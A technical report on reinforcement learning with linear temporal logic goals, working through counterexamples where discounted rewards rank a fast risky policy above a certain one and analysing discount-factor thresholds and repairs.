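# When discounted rewards for temporal logic goals rank a fast risky policy above a certain one: worked counterexamples and repairs

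## From a temporal formula to a discounted reward

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977, is a formal language for describing how a system should behave over time. An LTL formula can specify, for example, that a robot must keep returning to its charger and never enter a certain zone. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Since 2014, researchers have been combining the two. A designer writes the task as a formula, software turns the formula into a reward, and a standard learning algorithm looks for the behaviour that yields the most reward.

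The difficulty lies in the middle step. A formula is either true or false of a given course of events, while rewards add up, and ordinary discounting makes an early reward count for more than a late one. The behaviour with the highest total discounted reward can therefore be one that does the task quickly or often but sometimes fails permanently, even when a slower behaviour would never fail.

### Decision processes, policies and return

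A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual model of an agent that acts under uncertainty. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions for each state, and a probability P(s, a, s′) of landing in state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. For temporal tasks, each state also has a label that lists the basic facts that hold there, such as g for a good place or b for a bad one. A run is the infinite sequence of states the agent passes through.

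A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a memoryless policy depends only on the current state. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens next, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain.

If the agent receives reward r_t at time t, the discounted return of the run is the sum of γ^t · r_t over all t, where the discount factor γ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The value V of a policy is its expected return from the start state. Discounting keeps the sum finite. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that discounting also guarantees that standard learning algorithms converge to a single solution.

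If every reward lies between 0 and 1, V cannot exceed 1/(1−γ). Multiplying by 1−γ gives the normalised value (1−γ)V, which lies between 0 and 1 and is a weighted average of the rewards in which step t has weight (1−γ)γ^t. The first ten steps have about 65% of the total weight at γ = 0.9 and about 10% at γ = 0.99. Normalising multiplies every policy's value by the same number, so it doesn't change their ranking.

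### Three formulas

LTL builds formulas from labels, the connectives "and" (∧) and "not" (¬), and operators that refer to time. The basic temporal operator here is U, "until". The formula φ U ψ holds of a run if ψ holds at some step and φ holds at every step before it. F φ, "eventually φ", is shorthand for true U φ. G φ, "always φ", is shorthand for ¬F¬φ, which means that φ holds at every step.

*F goal* holds of any run that reaches a state with the label "goal" at least once. What the agent does afterwards is irrelevant.

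*GF g* requires that at every step (G), g holds now or later (F), so the run must visit g infinitely often. A run that visits g a thousand times and then never again fails. The reverse order, *FG g*, requires the agent to be in g all the time from some step onwards.

The formula *GF g ∧ G¬b* adds a safety condition, so the agent must visit g infinitely often and never visit b. This is a typical patrol task.

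The satisfaction probability of a policy is the probability that a run of that policy satisfies the formula. A learning agent cannot observe it directly. One visit to b refutes the patrol formula, but no finite part of a run can prove it, because the visits to g might later stop. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give this as the reason for using a substitute reward. The substitute is still a separate objective, and *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) defines expected discounted return and satisfaction probability separately.

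### An automaton for the patrol task

A Büchi automaton is a finite machine that reads an infinite sequence of labels, one per step, and changes state as it goes. Some of its states are accepting. The automaton accepts the sequence if it passes through accepting states infinitely often. For GF g ∧ G¬b three states are enough:

| Current state | Next label has neither g nor b | Next label has g but not b | Next label has b |
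|---|---|---|---|
| wait (initial) | wait | hit | trap |
| hit (accepting) | wait | hit | trap |
| trap | trap | trap | trap |

The automaton is in "hit" exactly when the latest label contained g and no b has ever appeared. Any b sends it to "trap", which it never leaves. Without the trap state and the last column, the table is an automaton for GF g. The automaton for F goal has only an initial state and an accepting state. The label "goal" moves it from the first to the second, where it stays. So even a task that the agent completes once produces infinitely many accepting visits.

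The three formulas above need no guesses, but not every formula is this simple. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express some LTL formulas, such as FG g, and unrestricted nondeterministic ones may have to guess the future. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that should accept every sequence of fair coin tosses but succeeds with probability zero when it must guess each toss in advance. Limit-deterministic Büchi automata cover all of LTL and allow guesses only before the first accepting visit, so the agent can make each guess as an extra action.

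### Building the product

The environment here has four cells. The formula and labels come from an example in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018), but the moves between cells are new.

- Cell 0 is the start and has no label. The action *careful* leads to cell 1 for certain. The action *gamble* leads to cell 2 with probability p and to cell 3 with probability 1−p.
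- Cell 1 has the label g. The only move is back to cell 0.
- Cell 2 has the label g. The only move is to stay.
- Cell 3 has the label b. The only move is back to cell 0.

Each state (s, q) of the product MDP pairs a cell s with an automaton state q. Action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability P(s, a, s′), the environment's probability of moving from s to s′. Here q′ is the state the automaton reaches from q after reading the label of s′.

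If the agent takes *careful* at (0, wait), it enters cell 1, the automaton reads g, and the pair becomes (1, hit). The next move returns the agent to the unlabelled cell 0, so the pair is (0, wait) again.

If the agent takes *gamble* and is lucky, it arrives at (2, hit). The automaton reads g at every later step, and the pair stays at (2, hit) forever. If the agent is unlucky, it arrives at (3, trap) and then walks back to cell 0, where the pair is (0, trap). From there it can still reach cells 1 and 2, but the pairs are then (1, trap) and (2, trap), and neither is accepting.

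The agent can reach seven of the twelve possible pairs. Two of these, (0, wait) and (0, trap), are the same physical place, but the agent can still satisfy the formula from (0, wait) and never from (0, trap). A reward that depended only on the cell would be given for visits to cell 1 in both situations, so the reward has to depend on the pair.

The agent can run the automaton alongside the environment and update it from the labels it observes, as in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2018), so nobody needs to write out the product in advance or know the transition probabilities. It is also enough to consider memoryless policies on the product. Bozkurt and colleagues rely on a known result that the best of these yields a best policy for the original environment, with the automaton's state serving as the policy's memory.

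Voloshin and colleagues use the label of the cell being entered, as this report does, whereas Bozkurt and colleagues use the label of the cell being left. Under the second convention, every accepting visit comes one step later. With a single γ for all steps, this delay multiplies every return by γ, so it cannot change a ranking.

### Where runs end up

A memoryless policy on the product induces a finite Markov chain. We call a set of states closed if no transition leads out of it and every state in it can reach every other (a bottom strongly connected component). Because the chain is finite, a run eventually enters a closed set with probability one, and then visits every state in that set infinitely often.

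So, except for runs whose total probability is zero, a run satisfies the formula exactly when the closed set it ends in contains an accepting state. Shao's thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), includes the formal version, in which the satisfaction probability is 1 from any state in an accepting closed set and 0 from any state in a rejecting one. The policy's satisfaction probability is therefore the probability of ending in an accepting closed set.

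In the four-cell example, an agent that always takes *careful* stays in the closed set {(0, wait), (1, hit)}. This set contains an accepting state, so the satisfaction probability is one. We call any policy with satisfaction probability one a certain policy. An agent that takes *gamble* ends at (2, hit) with probability p and otherwise in a closed set of trap pairs, so its satisfaction probability is p. If p is below one, the policy is risky.

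By a criterion in *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025), a policy is certain if an accepting state remains reachable from every state the policy can reach. Checking this takes no arithmetic, because neither the sizes of the probabilities nor the time the agent takes matters. A gamble that fails once in a million tries violates the criterion just as a coin toss does.

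### Paying the agent at accepting states

The obvious way to turn the temporal formula into a reward is to reward the agent in accepting states of the product. The constant-discount scheme does this with a reward of 1 in those states and 0 in all others, and it discounts every time step by the same γ.

Hasanbeig and colleagues published a version of it in 2018. The agent receives a fixed positive reward for reaching the accepting states it currently needs to visit and zero otherwise, and their experiments used γ = 0.9. They stated that maximising the expected reward is equivalent to maximising the probability of satisfying the formula. They also count a policy as "satisfying" if its satisfaction probability is above zero, so a guarantee of finding a satisfying policy ensures only a nonzero probability. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues call the approach "technically flawed" in *On the Uniqueness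 of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024).

Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, still build on this reward with a single γ, and add smaller rewards for progress through the automaton. They note that these extra rewards leave the set of optimal policies unchanged, so they can speed up learning but cannot correct a reward whose optimal policy is wrong.

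Their measure of success would not expose such an error either. On a slippery grid where the agent has to visit two places infinitely often, they report the average number of completed cycles, which was 4.54 for their method and 3.94 for the older one. This is a sensible measure of activity, but a policy can complete more cycles on average and still be less likely to satisfy the formula.

Under the constant-discount scheme, a run that visits accepting states at times t₁, t₂, t₃, … has return γ^t₁ + γ^t₂ + γ^t₃ + …. If the run stops with probability 1−γ after each step, the normalised value (1−γ)V is the probability that the agent is in an accepting state when it stops. At γ = 0.9, it stops at step 9 on average, whereas the satisfaction probability depends only on the infinite future.

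The discounted value can be far from the probability of satisfying the formula. The *careful* policy visits an accepting state at times 1, 3, 5 and so on, so V = γ/(1−γ²) and the normalised value is γ/(1+γ). At γ = 0.9 the normalised value is only 0.47, even though the policy satisfies the formula with probability one. Conversely, an agent that makes one careful round trip, then gambles and loses, still collects a return of 0.9 on a run that fails the formula.

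A gap of this kind is harmless as long as the policies stay in the right order. In a ranking inversion, the reward gives a risky policy a higher expected return than a certain one. Whether this happens for a given pair of policies can depend on γ as well as on p. An inversion does damage only when the risky policy has a higher expected return than every certain policy, because even a perfect learner will then choose a risky policy. Under discounting, some optimal policy is always deterministic and memoryless. In the four-cell example, such a policy must either always be careful at (0, wait) or gamble there at once, so no other policy can have a higher expected return than both.

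Hahn and colleagues gave the correct order for one such pair in their 2018 paper. A policy that is sure to make an accepting transition every ten steps is better than one that makes an accepting transition at every step but has a 50% chance of never accepting at all, because the formula depends only on whether accepting transitions go on forever. The return also depends on when those transitions start and how far apart they are, so a late start or long gaps alone can cause an inversion. A designer needs to know the range of γ and p for which this happens.

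## A goal reached once: how delay favours the risky route

That range is easiest to find for the formula F goal, because only delay can cause an inversion there. Once a run reaches the goal, the automaton stays in its accepting state forever, so all policies collect reward at the same rate from then on.

### Two routes to one goal

An agent at a start cell has two routes. The risky route reaches the goal in one step with probability p = 0.9 and otherwise drops the agent into a trap. The certain route is a corridor that reaches the goal after exactly ten steps. The risky route satisfies the formula with probability 0.9 and the corridor with probability 1, so the corridor is better by that measure, however long it is.

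Suppose first that the agent receives a single reward of 1 on arrival. A run that arrives at step T has return γ^T, and a run that never arrives has return 0. The expected return is 0.9γ for the risky route and γ^10 for the corridor. At γ = 0.95 these values are 0.855 and 0.599, which is a ranking inversion. A perfect learner would choose the risky route and fail one run in ten on a task that it could always complete. At γ = 0.99 the values are 0.891 and 0.904, so the corridor correctly ranks first.

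The general rule takes one line. Let the risky route arrive at step m with probability p, and let the certain route arrive d steps later. The risky route has the higher return when pγ^m > γ^(m+d), and dividing by γ^m leaves

γ^d < p.

Steps that both routes need cancel out, so only the extra delay d matters. Solving for γ gives the threshold p^(1/d), below which the risky route ranks above the certain one. With p = 0.9 and d = 9, the threshold is 0.9^(1/9) ≈ 0.9884.

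The rule sets no lower limit on p. At γ = 0.95, nine extra steps multiply the return by 0.63, so a route that fails more than a third of the time can still beat the corridor. With 100 extra steps the factor is 0.006, and a route with a 1% chance of success can beat it.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) give a delay inversion of the same kind in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. One policy succeeds with probability p and has value pγ. The other always succeeds, but needs one extra step with probability 1−q and two with probability q, so its value is (1−q)γ² + qγ³. They prove that the ranking of the two policies changes at exactly one discount factor, which lies between p and 1. For p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, this discount factor is about 0.932.

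### Paying once, at every step or at a fixed date

The constant-discount scheme gives a reward at every step in an accepting state, so a run that arrives at step T collects γ^T + γ^(T+1) + …, which equals γ^T/(1−γ). This multiplies every policy's return under a single reward by the same factor, 1/(1−γ), so switching between the two schemes can't correct the ranking. At γ = 0.95 the risky route now returns 17.1 and the certain route 12.0, and the threshold is still 0.9884.

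Values that give a single reward, when the goal is first reached, are common. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) point out that a run that first visits the target at step k should count as 1, but discounted learning credits it with γ^k. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a value that gives a reward only at the first safe arrival, and notes that it is positive in exactly the same cases as the undiscounted value. Discounting therefore does not change which policies have some chance of success, but it can change how those policies are ranked.

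Giving every successful run its reward at the same time step does help. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) considers tasks with a horizon of H steps. If every episode lasts exactly H steps and the reward comes only at the end, each policy's expected return is γ^H times its probability of success, so discounting doesn't change the ranking. With H = 10 and γ = 0.95, the risky route has a return of 0.539 and the corridor 0.599. But if episodes stop as soon as the agent succeeds or fails, as they commonly do in reinforcement learning, the reward comes at the stopping time and early success is worth more again.

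The drawback of the fixed date is that it imposes a deadline. The agent must now reach the goal within H steps, and a safe route that needs longer counts as a failure.

### A certain route of random length

The safe option is often an action that works only some of the time. Suppose that each attempt reaches the goal with probability q = 0.1 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, unharmed. The probability of n failures in a row is 0.9^n, which tends to zero, so an agent that keeps trying has satisfaction probability one. It needs ten steps on average, as many as the corridor takes.

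With a single payment on arrival, the value V of this policy satisfies V = qγ + (1−q)γV: either the attempt works, or the agent is back at the start one step later. Solving gives

V = qγ / (1 − (1−q)γ).

The risky route still has value pγ. Comparing the two, the order inverts exactly when

γ < (p − q) / (p(1 − q)),

which is 0.8/0.81 ≈ 0.9877 for these numbers. If q is at least p, the right-hand side is zero or negative and no inversion is possible. The safe attempt is then at least as likely to work at once, and its failures cost only time.

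An agent could also try the safe action a few times and then gamble, but as in the four-cell example, no such plan has a higher return than the better of the two pure policies.

The threshold is slightly lower than the corridor's, although the mean arrival time is the same. The reason is that γ^T is a convex function of T, so the early arrivals add more to the return than the late ones take away. Between the two thresholds, at γ = 0.988 for instance, the gamble beats the corridor but loses to the repeated attempts:

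| γ | Risky route | Corridor of ten steps | Repeated attempts, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.599 | 0.655 |
| 0.98 | 0.882 | 0.817 | 0.831 |
| 0.988 | 0.889 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.904 | 0.908 |
| 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

A designer who knows only the certain route's mean arrival time L can still find a safe γ. For every arrival time T, γ^T is at least 1 − (1−γ)T, so the route's expected return is at least 1 − (1−γ)L. This exceeds the risky route's return, pγ, whenever 1−γ is below (1−p)/(L−p). For L = 10 and p = 0.9, any γ above about 0.989 is safe, however the arrival times are spread.

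Adalat and colleagues give a bound that assumes only that every episode ends within H steps. The discounted return then lies between γ^H times the probability of success and that probability itself, so choosing γ ≥ (1−ξ)^(1/H) keeps the return within ξ of the probability. For the corridor, H = 10 and ξ = 0.1 give γ ≥ 0.9895, which is only a little stricter than the exact threshold.

The repeated attempts at the safe action have no such deadline. With a ten-step limit, they would succeed with probability only 0.65, and the gamble really would be the better policy. The safe action is more likely to succeed than the gamble only if the limit is at least 22 steps.

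### Running the recipe backwards

So far we have fixed the environment and derived the threshold from it. We can also use the same rule to start from γ and choose the environment. For any γ and p below one, discounting ranks the risky route above the certain one whenever the certain route is longer by more than ln p / ln γ steps.

At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.9 this ratio is 10.48, so 11 extra steps suffice. The corridor then has 12 steps and a return of 0.886, against 0.891 for the gamble. The table gives the smallest whole number of extra steps that produces an inversion:

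| γ | p = 0.99 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.98 | 1 | 6 | 35 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 11 | 69 |
| 0.998 | 6 | 53 | 347 |

Three of these discount factors come from *DeepLTL*, in which Jackermeier and Abate (2024) trained agents to follow many different LTL formulas. They used γ = 0.94 on a 7×7 grid of letters, 0.98 in a flat world of overlapping coloured regions and 0.998 for a simulated robot with continuous controls. They discount every step because they want efficient policies, even if the satisfaction probability is "slightly reduced".

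The size of the reduction depends on the length of the safe detour. At γ = 0.94, a ten-step detour has a lower return than any immediate gamble that succeeds more than 54% of the time. This threshold is worth calculating before using the same γ in an environment where a wrong move can be fatal.

With the repeated attempts, the recipe works without a longer corridor. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.9, lowering q from 0.1 to any value below p(1−γ)/(1−pγ) ≈ 0.083 is enough. The map and the set of actions stay the same. Only q changes, and a learning agent doesn't know q at the outset.

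Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, use this device to prove a much stronger result. Their example also has a gamble and a slow route that is sure to arrive. They allow any discounted reward machine, a finite automaton that remembers past events and outputs the reward, so the designer is free to choose other rewards than 1 and 0. The argument has three steps:

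1. The reward has to give a run that reaches the goal at once a higher return than a run that waits forever. Otherwise it already fails in an environment where those are the only two outcomes. Call the difference ε.
2. Because of discounting, there is a step t after which all remaining rewards together are worth at most ε/2.
3. Make the slow route so slow that the agent is almost certainly still waiting at step t. Its return can then exceed that of waiting forever by little more than ε/2. A gamble with p close enough to one has a higher return, although it sometimes fails.

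The proof does not require the reward machine to be finite, so a reward that depends on the whole history fails in the same way. This is one reason no discount factor chosen in advance is safe for an unknown environment.

### Why the inversion disappears in a fixed environment

The recipe depends on fixing γ first and then building an environment for which that γ fails. If the environment comes first and is finite, some γ below one always removes the delay inversion. In the corridor example, p stays at 0.9 while γ^9 approaches one as γ does, so γ^9 eventually exceeds p.

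The same holds for more than two policies. With a single reward on arrival, a policy's expected return is the average of γ^T over all runs, counting runs that never arrive as 0. As γ approaches 1, γ^T approaches 1 for every run that arrives, so the expected return approaches the probability of reaching the goal. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proves this limit.

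A finite environment has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a positive gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. Once every policy's return differs from its limit by less than half that gap, only a policy with the best satisfaction probability can have the highest return.

Ayoub and colleagues also show that the ranking eventually stops changing as γ approaches one. If episodes have a bounded length, the difference between two policies' returns is a polynomial in γ, and a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere has finitely many roots. Beyond the largest root below one, the order of any two policies stays the same. The argument also works without a bound on the length, although the returns are then ratios of polynomials. The value of γ beyond which the set of optimal policies stays the same is called the Blackwell discount factor, after David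 Blackwell's 1962 work on decision processes.

Above that point, the optimal policies have the highest possible probability of success, and among those they are the fastest. For γ near one, the return is approximately p(1 − (1−γ)L), where L is now the mean arrival time of the successful runs. The probability p dominates, and L only breaks ties. (Later sections return to the deliberate use of this preference for speed.)

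Ayoub and colleagues tested the idea on language models, where each token of reasoning is a step and a correct final answer is the goal. They trained Qwen3 1.7B on school mathematics problems with several discount factors. Lower values of γ reliably shortened the answers but could also reduce accuracy, as expected when γ falls below the threshold. The larger Qwen2.5 7B, with γ tuned to preserve accuracy in training, gave 22% shorter answers on similar problems and still solved 91% of them. These experiments don't isolate an inversion as cleanly as the corridor does, because training failures can also lower accuracy, but they suggest that the trade-off between speed and success matters outside toy examples.

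A discount factor just above the threshold also leaves little room for estimation error. At γ = 0.99 the corridor's value exceeds the gamble's by only 0.013, although its satisfaction probability is higher by 0.1. A learner whose value estimates are off by about 0.02 may still choose the gamble. At γ = 0.999 the lead is 0.091, close to the difference in satisfaction probability.

### The discount factor as a price and as a clock

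The rule γ^d < p also means that γ sets an exchange rate between steps and probability. An agent that maximises discounted return is indifferent between arriving for certain d steps later and arriving now with probability γ^d. At γ = 0.99, one step of delay lowers the return as much as a 1% relative fall in the probability of success, and ten steps lower it as much as a fall of about 9.6%. A designer who would accept at most a 1% relative fall in that probability to save 100 steps needs a γ of about 0.9999.

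The rate applies to ratios of probabilities. Going from certainty to 0.99 is equivalent to the same number of steps of delay as going from 0.5 to 0.495, so discounting adds no extra penalty for giving up certainty.

Research on planning has long treated this trade-off as a choice for the designer. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, compare two cases. Someone travelling to a concert can sensibly take a cheap flight with a risky connection, because missing the concert loses only the price of the ticket. For climbers on Mount Everest, the plan should first maximise the probability of success and only then reduce cost. Kolobov and colleagues model the first case with a finite penalty for failure, and show that a high enough penalty leads to the same policies as the second. Moving γ towards one has a similar effect. An LTL formula by itself puts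 the probability of success first, as in the Everest case, and does not specify cost. A designer who uses it with γ = 0.95 therefore applies the concert case's trade-off to an Everest-type task.

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a discounted version of LTL in which "eventually goal" has the value γ^n if the goal first holds at step n, and 0 if it never does. This value is exactly the discounted return when the goal is rewarded only once. An agent that takes the risky route at γ = 0.95 has therefore solved the discounted task correctly, but that task is different from F goal.

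If we again treat 1−γ as the chance that the run stops after each step, the return from a single reward at the goal is the probability of reaching the goal before the run stops. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) describes discounted reachability in this way.

At γ = 0.95 the clock runs for about 20 steps on average, and the agent's probability of getting through the corridor falls from 1 to 0.599. The gamble takes one step, so it succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. If a robot faces a 5% risk of permanent shutdown at every step, the gamble is the right decision. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that a single γ describes such a risk accurately only if the risk is the same everywhere. If the robot faces no such risk, discounting adds an imaginary risk of failure to the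 safe route, and that risk grows with every step of the corridor.

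## A goal that must recur: how visit frequency favours the risky loop

With the formula F goal, all successful runs earn reward at the same rate once they reach the goal, so in any given environment a high enough γ removes the inversion. The patrol formula GF g ∧ G¬b does not guarantee this, because its automaton is in the accepting state only when the agent has just entered g. An agent that walks back and forth between g and another place therefore satisfies the formula but earns nothing for much of the way. The formula requires only that the visits never stop, but the constant-discount scheme also gives more reward for frequent visits. We call an inversion with this cause a frequency inversion.

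### Two loops that start together

Voloshin and colleagues give an example with one decision. The certain action leads straight to an accepting state, which the agent then revisits every second step. The risky action leads with probability p to an accepting state where the agent stays forever, and otherwise to a trap. The actions *careful* and *gamble* in the four-cell environment offer the same choice.

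The certain policy visits accepting states at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. The risky policy, if it is lucky, visits them at every step from step 1. The expected returns are

- certain: γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1−γ²)
- risky: p(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = pγ/(1−γ)

Both policies can make their first visit at step 1, so neither has a head start and the factor γ cancels. This leaves the comparison that Voloshin and colleagues make, 1/(1−γ²) against p/(1−γ). Multiplying both by 1−γ², which equals (1−γ)(1+γ), turns it into 1 against p(1+γ). The order therefore inverts exactly when

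γ > 1/p − 1.

| p | Inversion for every γ above | Risky return at γ = 0.95 | Certain return at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.667 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.111 | 17.1 | 9.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.0101 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

If p is at most 1/2, the threshold is at least 1 and no inversion occurs.

The two returns are much further apart here than in the corridor example, where they differed by only 0.013 at γ = 0.99 and a noisy learner could easily confuse them. At the same γ, with p = 0.9, the risky policy returns 89.1 and the certain one 49.7. Even a learner with mediocre value estimates would find the risky policy, and more training would not change its choice.

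### For any γ, or for any p?

With p = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, the certain policy returns 0.667 and the risky one 0.6, which is the right order. Voloshin and colleagues therefore go too far in stating that, for p between 1/2 and 1, the agent would choose the risky action "for any" γ between 0 and 1.

For every γ above zero, any p between 1/(1+γ) and 1 produces an inversion. This range starts at about 0.667 when γ = 0.5 and at about 0.909 when γ = 0.1. So a designer who doesn't know p can't choose a γ that is guaranteed to avoid an inversion for this pair of loops.

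The exception also has little practical use. For p = 0.9, the order is right only if γ is at most 0.111, and at that value a reward two steps away counts for about 1% of an immediate one. An agent with such a low γ would struggle to learn to reach anything many steps away, such as a charger in the next room.

In an appendix to *DeepLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate adapt the example with p = 0.99 and state that the inversion holds for all γ between 0.01 and 1. The exact lower limit is 1/99, or about 0.0101, which they round to 0.01. In their version the reward-maximising agent fails one run in a hundred, which fits their view that a slightly lower satisfaction probability can be acceptable in exchange for efficiency. But at γ = 0.94, the lowest of the three discount factors they trained with, the agent prefers the risky loop whenever p exceeds 1/1.94, or about 0.515, so it could fail almost half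 the time on a task that it could always complete.

### Why a higher discount factor makes it worse

Raising γ corrected the delay inversion, but here it favours the risky policy. The normalised values are γ/(1+γ) for the certain policy and pγ for the risky one, so the certain policy's value is 1/(p(1+γ)) times the risky policy's. This ratio falls from nearly 1/p to nearly 1/(2p) as γ rises.

A very low γ puts almost all the weight on the first visit. Both loops can make that visit at step 1, but only the certain action is sure to. A higher γ gives more weight to later steps, and the certain policy earns nothing on every second one.

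As γ approaches one, the normalised values approach 1/2 and p. These are the long-run frequencies of accepting visits, with the risky policy's frequency of one multiplied by its chance of getting there. For any memoryless policy on a finite product, the limit is

the sum over closed sets C of Pr(the run ends in C) · f(C),

where f(C) is the long-run fraction of time that a run in C spends in accepting states. The satisfaction probability is almost the same sum. The only difference is that every closed set with an accepting state counts as 1, however small f(C) is.

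For F goal, the automaton never leaves its accepting state, so f(C) is 1 in every accepting closed set and the two sums agree. This is why a high γ was enough in the previous section. For GF g, f(C) can be any fraction above zero. Suppose one policy succeeds with certainty and has visit frequency f, while a risky policy succeeds with probability p and has visit frequency f′ when it does. If p·f′ > f, the risky policy ranks higher for every γ close enough to one, so raising γ further cannot repair the order.

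### Longer patrols

Suppose that the certain loop takes k steps, with one accepting visit per round, and still makes its first visit at step 1. The comparison is now 1/(1−γ^k) against p/(1−γ), and the order inverts when

p(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(k−1)) > 1.

The left side rises from p to pk as γ increases. An inversion occurs only if pk is greater than one, and then for every γ above a single threshold.

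This rule applies to a comparison that Hahn and colleagues made in 2018 between a policy that is sure to accept every ten steps and one that has a 50% chance of accepting at every step and a 50% chance of never accepting. Here k = 10 and p = 0.5, so pk = 5 and the threshold is about 0.5005. At γ = 0.99, the certain policy returns 10.4 and the risky one 49.5. The constant-discount scheme therefore wrongly ranks the risky policy higher at practically every discount factor anyone would use.

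The risky policy could succeed much less often and still have the higher return. With k = 10, an 11% chance of success is enough once γ exceeds about 0.979. If the patrol takes 100 steps, a 2% chance is enough once γ exceeds about 0.984. So the further apart the places that the agent must keep visiting, the more risk an agent maximising this return will accept to reach a spot where it can collect reward at every step.

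A γ of at most 1−p is safe however long the patrol takes, because the reward for the certain policy's first visit is then at least as large as the gamble's total expected discounted reward. For p = 0.9 this means a γ of at most 0.1, which is no more practical than the limit for the two-step loop.

### A risk on every step

So far the agent has taken the risk only once. In many environments the danger recurs, as when a robot takes a short cut past a staircase on every lap. Suppose the risky loop is accepting at every step, but each step also carries a 1% chance of falling into the trap. The agent lasts about 100 steps on average and eventually falls in with probability one, so its probability of satisfying the goal is zero.

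The probability of still being in the loop at step t is 0.99^t, so the expected return is 0.99γ/(1−0.99γ). Against the certain two-step loop this gives:

| γ | Risk at every step, satisfaction probability 0 | Certain loop, satisfaction probability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.17 | 4.74 |
| 0.95 | 15.81 | 9.74 |
| 0.99 | 49.25 | 49.75 |
| 0.999 | 90.0 | 499.7 |

The order is wrong for every γ between about 0.0102 and 0.9898. At the common settings of 0.9 and 0.95, a policy that is certain to fail scores well above one that is certain to succeed.

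Raising γ helps in this case, unlike in the single gamble. The only closed set the risky policy can end in is the trap, so its normalised value tends to zero as γ approaches 1, while the certain policy's tends to 1/2. A designer who sees an agent take repeated risks may therefore raise γ and find that the problem goes away, but the same change makes a single early gamble more attractive.

### Average reward has the same fault

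A frequency inversion gets worse as discounting weakens, so removing discounting does not fix it. A policy's average reward is its long-run mean reward per time step. With a reward of 1 in accepting states, this equals the limit above, which is 1/2 for the certain two-step loop and p for the gamble. Voloshin and colleagues use these two numbers to explain their example.

Hahn and colleagues had already made this point in Example 2 of their 2018 paper, using the formula GF g ∧ G¬b. Their diagram shows a grid of four cells. Cell 0, the start, has no label, Cell 1 is blue (b), and Cells 2 and 3 are green (g). One action in Cell 0 begins a strategy that satisfies the formula with probability one. The other leads to green Cell 2 with probability p and to blue Cell 1 with probability 1−p. Their automaton has one accepting transition rather than an accepting state, and it takes this transition whenever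 it reads g and has not yet read b.

Every accepting transition earns the same positive reward, and all other transitions earn nothing. If p > 1/2, the strategy with the highest average reward takes the risky action in Cell 0 and, if it reaches Cell 2, the action that keeps collecting rewards. Hahn and colleagues add that this strategy is also optimal under discounting when the discount factor is large. For the two-step loop, "large" means any γ above 1/p − 1, the threshold derived above.

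The example's formula is simple enough for a deterministic Büchi automaton, so the agent has no guesses to make, and some strategy satisfies it with probability one. The failure therefore comes from adding up visits, not from a difficult automaton or a task that the agent cannot fully complete. Added memory allows more elaborate uses of average reward. For instance, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2026) translates formulas that remain true when any finite beginning is added to a run.

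### When no discount factor works

A low γ protects against the frequency inversion and a high γ against the delay inversion. If the certain policy both starts later and visits less often, there may be no γ that protects against both.

To see this, make one change to the first example. The certain action now leads to the other state of its loop, the one that isn't accepting. The agent visits accepting states at steps 2, 4, 6 and so on, one step later than before. Its return is γ²/(1−γ²), against pγ/(1−γ) for the gamble, and the order inverts when

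p(1+γ) > γ.

Dividing by 1+γ gives p > γ/(1+γ). The right-hand side is below 1/2 for every γ below one. So if p is at least 1/2, the order is wrong for every discount factor. The table gives normalised values for p = 0.6:

| γ | Certain loop, first visit at step 1 | Certain loop, first visit at step 2 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.009 | 0.060 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.300 |
| 0.9 | 0.474 | 0.426 | 0.540 |
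| 0.99 | 0.497 | 0.493 | 0.594 |
| 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.599 |

In the first two rows, the loop that starts at once has a higher value than the gamble, but the loop that starts one step later never does. At low γ, the late start lowers its value too much. When γ is high enough to make the delay negligible, the gaps between visits keep its value below the gamble's.

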